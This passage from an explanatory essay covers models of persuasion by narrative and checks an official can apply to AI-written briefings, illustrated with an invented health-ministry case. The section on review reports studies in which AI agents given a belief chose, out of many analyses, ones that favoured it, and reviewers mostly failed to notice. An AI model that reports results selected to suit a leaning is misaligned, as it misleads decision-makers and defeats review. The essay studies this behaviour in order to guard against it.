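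A cut that large can do harm. Suppose something changed after the second failure, so that 80% is the right forecast. An investor who cuts the fit by 90% rejects the true story, because its fit drops from 1/12 to 1/120, below her default's 1/60. If she is open to any explanation, the adviser can tell her that founders in the top sixth of success rates always have exactly this record and nobody else does. That story's fit drops from 1/6 to 1/60, which ties with her default. She accepts it and forecasts 92%. The true story fits the record less well than the invented one, so as the cut gets larger, she rejects the true story first.

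*Averaging.* Counting the stories lowered the investor's forecast, but averaging can also make a listener easier to persuade. Pat rejected the broker's claim that only good funds have high years because it fit the data less well than his own explanation (20% against 35%). If he averages the two, the broker's claim gets a weight of 20/55, or 36%. Since that claim implies that the fund is certainly good, his belief rises to 64%, and he invests. Schwartzstein and Sunderam show that, in general, averaging makes a listener harder to persuade if her default explanation fits the data badly and easier to persuade if it fits well. Because averaging gives some weight even to absurd stories, she can reduce the danger by first removing any that known cases contradict.

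*Holding the adviser to his earlier story.* In another extension, an entrepreneur starts two companies, and the adviser offers an explanation after each result. The investor is open to any story. Schwartzstein and Sunderam calculate her final forecast under three rules for treating his first story:

| | Two failures | One of each | Two successes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct forecast | 25% | 50% | 75% |
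| He speaks only once, at the end | 83% | 92% | 83% |
| His second story must agree with his first | 83% | 92% | 83% |
| His first story becomes her default | 100% | 75% | 100% |
| His first story changes her prior | 88% | 63% | 88% |

Requiring agreement doesn't restrict him at all. After the first result, he tells her that it was bound to happen and that she can learn nothing from it, which leaves him free to say what he likes after the second. When his first story becomes her default, he does even better on average. After a first failure, he gives her a story in which a second failure is impossible. If a second failure does happen, her default can't explain the record at all, and she will accept any story he offers. Only the last rule makes him less effective on average than if he spoke only once, and even then her forecast is too high whatever the record.

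Advisers who dismiss early results as meaningless and then read a great deal into later ones deserve suspicion. A better rule would bar them from offering a new explanation after the new data arrive. Schwartzstein and Sunderam expect this to reduce persuasion but not end it, and leave the analysis to future work.

In *Strategic communication of narratives* (Bauch and Foerster, 2025), the listener knows how much the adviser wants to exaggerate and allows for it. In one example, a politician's record has two good outcomes and one bad one. Each outcome reflects either her ability or pure luck, and at least one reflects ability. She knows which ones do, and she wants voters to rate her slightly higher than the truth, by between 5 and 7.5 points.

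A wary voter knows that she would exaggerate if she could, so he can't trust a precise claim from her. She can still credibly tell him whether the true reading is the lowest, the second lowest, or one of the three highest. If she says it is one of the three highest, he adopts the one that fits best, which gives a rating of 75%. A naive voter starts with the true reading but switches to hers if it fits at least as well.

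| Correct rating | Wary voter's rating | Naive voter's rating |
|---|---|---|
| 33% | 33% | 33% |
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 60% | 75% | 67% |
| 67% | 75% | 75% |
| 75% | 75% | 75% |

When the correct rating is 60%, the wary voter ends up further from the truth than the naive one, because his suspicion stops the politician from exaggerating modestly to 67%, which would have been better for both of them. When the correct rating is 50%, his wariness protects him completely. If each possible reading of the record is equally likely, the wary voter's average error is 4.5 points, compared with 6.2 for the naive voter.

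The comparison favors the naive voter, because he starts with the truth and the wary one doesn't. Bauch and Foerster prove more generally that the adviser never does better with a wary listener of this kind than with a naive one. They plan a laboratory experiment to test whether people take an adviser's motives into account.

This kind of wariness also requires the listener to know which way the adviser is biased and by how much. An official reading an AI system's explanation often knows neither.

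### An invented ministry briefing

In an invented example, a health ministry is deciding whether to pay for text-message reminders at all 40 of its outpatient clinics. Missed appointments fell last year in 12 of the 16 clinics that already send reminders and in 12 of the 24 that don't. An official receives an AI-written briefing that recommends reminders everywhere. According to the briefing, reminders work, and the four reminder clinics that saw no improvement started sending them too late in the year.

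Before reading it, she wrote down a prior. Six of the 20 similar schemes that the ministry had evaluated had worked, so she started at 30%. By default, she assumed that a gap like this would appear after a year in 60% of schemes that work and 30% of those that don't, because well-run clinics tend to volunteer first. The fit, or the chance of seeing this gap under her assumptions, was therefore 39% (18% + 21%), and the scheme was 46% likely to work (18 ÷ 39). She would pay for it at 60%. An explanation could raise her estimate to at most 30 ÷ 39, or 77%, so a good enough one could persuade her, and she needed to look further.

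The ministry requires staff to attach a log of every prompt and draft. The log shows that a colleague asked for "the case for extending the reminder scheme" and that this was the third draft. The first draft, which answered a neutral question, had suggested a different explanation, a new booking system at some clinics.

She asks someone else to give the same figures to another company's AI system and request the strongest case that reminders make no difference. The rival brief contains this table, which she checks against the ministry's records:

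| | Clinics with reminders where missed appointments fell | Clinics without reminders where they fell |
|---|---|---|
| New booking system | 10 of 10 | 6 of 6 |
| Old booking system | 2 of 6 | 6 of 18 |

Among clinics with the same booking system, reminders made no visible difference. The four clinics that supposedly started too late all had the old system.

The rival brief doesn't settle the question. An AI system asked for the strongest case against a scheme will usually produce one. Also, only six clinics had both reminders and the old booking system. Every clinic with the new system improved, so the results there could not reveal any benefit from reminders. The rival brief is useful because she learned from it which table to look up.

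It also gives her two predictions to compare. Of the 18 clinics with the old system and no reminders, she has the ministry choose eight by lottery to start sending them. If the briefing is right and the booking system doesn't matter, missed appointments should fall in about six of the eight. If the rival brief is right, they should fall in two or three. Before the trial starts, she gets the authors of both briefs to agree in writing on how to read the results:

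- Six or more clinics with a fall counts for the briefing. If the rival brief is right, this has a 2% chance of happening.
- Three or fewer counts against it. If the briefing is right, this has a 3% chance of happening.
- Four or five settles little. This has a 29% chance if the briefing is right and a 24% chance if the rival brief is.

The ten clinics that the lottery didn't choose show what would have happened without reminders, for instance if a mild winter led more patients everywhere to keep their appointments. The test delays any benefit to those clinics by perhaps a year. If reminders cost almost nothing, she could reasonably send them everywhere at once and accept that she won't learn whether they work.

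### What review catches

The evidence on AI-written analyses suggests that even a good reviewer will miss a lot if the ministry sends them only the finished briefing.

Miao and colleagues gave AI agents opposite beliefs on four disputed questions, such as whether coffee is good for health, and asked them to analyse the same data rigorously. Each agent tried 100 analyses in ten rounds and then chose one to report. The reports usually leaned towards the belief the agent had been given. An AI reviewer passed 86% of the reports, with similar rates for both sides. Three people with PhD-level training in statistics or a related field each reviewed the same sample of 40 reports, and at least two of the three passed 78% of them. Each report was mostly sound by itself, so the reviewers could not tell that the agent had picked it from 100 analyses because it suited a belief.

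This differs from the earlier experiments, in which telling an AI analyst what to believe made little difference. Miao and colleagues' agents had many more chances to act on the belief, because they saw each round's results before deciding what to try next. An official whose staff let an AI system keep trying analyses should therefore worry more about its leanings than those experiments suggested.

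Reviewers seem to do better when they can see how the work was done. Bertran and colleagues used an auditor that had the full record. It rejected only about a fifth of the analyses produced without instructions to look for support, compared with more than half of the rest. The two studies used different data and instructions, so this comparison is only suggestive. Bertran and colleagues recommend that anyone publishing an AI analysis also publish the prompts and report many analyses together, as the ministry's log and rival brief begin to do.

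A reviewer could also ask for the same analysis on scrambled data. When Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration figures so that they had no real connection with attitudes to welfare, agents with opposite beliefs still reported opposite effects, although the gap between them was less than half as large as before. If the official's AI system makes an equally confident case for reminders after someone has shuffled which clinics sent them, she should ignore its confidence in the original analysis.

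Fixing the plan in advance probably helps only if the plan is detailed. Miao and colleagues and Bertran and colleagues both specified exactly which quantity the agents should estimate, and the conclusions still diverged. But in the first round of the coffee study and the other three studies, agents with opposite beliefs got nearly identical results. They diverged as they saw results and chose what to try next. This suggests that a ministry should fix the whole analysis beforehand, including which clinics to count and what to adjust for, though neither study tested a plan that complete.

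Most of the eight checks have not been tested as protection for a listener. The m-value measures how unusual an analysis is, but Miao and colleagues didn't test whether seeing it helps decision-makers choose better. Bertran and colleagues didn't test whether readers make good use of a published prompt. Barron and Fries tested protections on listeners and detected no benefit. The investors in their study failed to recognise a completely true story next to a rival one, which suggests that officials shouldn't be given two briefs without the records to check them.

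None of these experiments took place in a government. Ministries can publish evaluation plans in advance, appoint a team to argue against a proposal, or make analysts score every piece of evidence against each possible explanation. Experiments with online volunteers and AI agents can't show how well such procedures work under deadlines, with a superior who wants a particular answer. A ministry could study this directly by choosing at random which briefings get a rival brief and a written prediction, and comparing how the decisions turn out.
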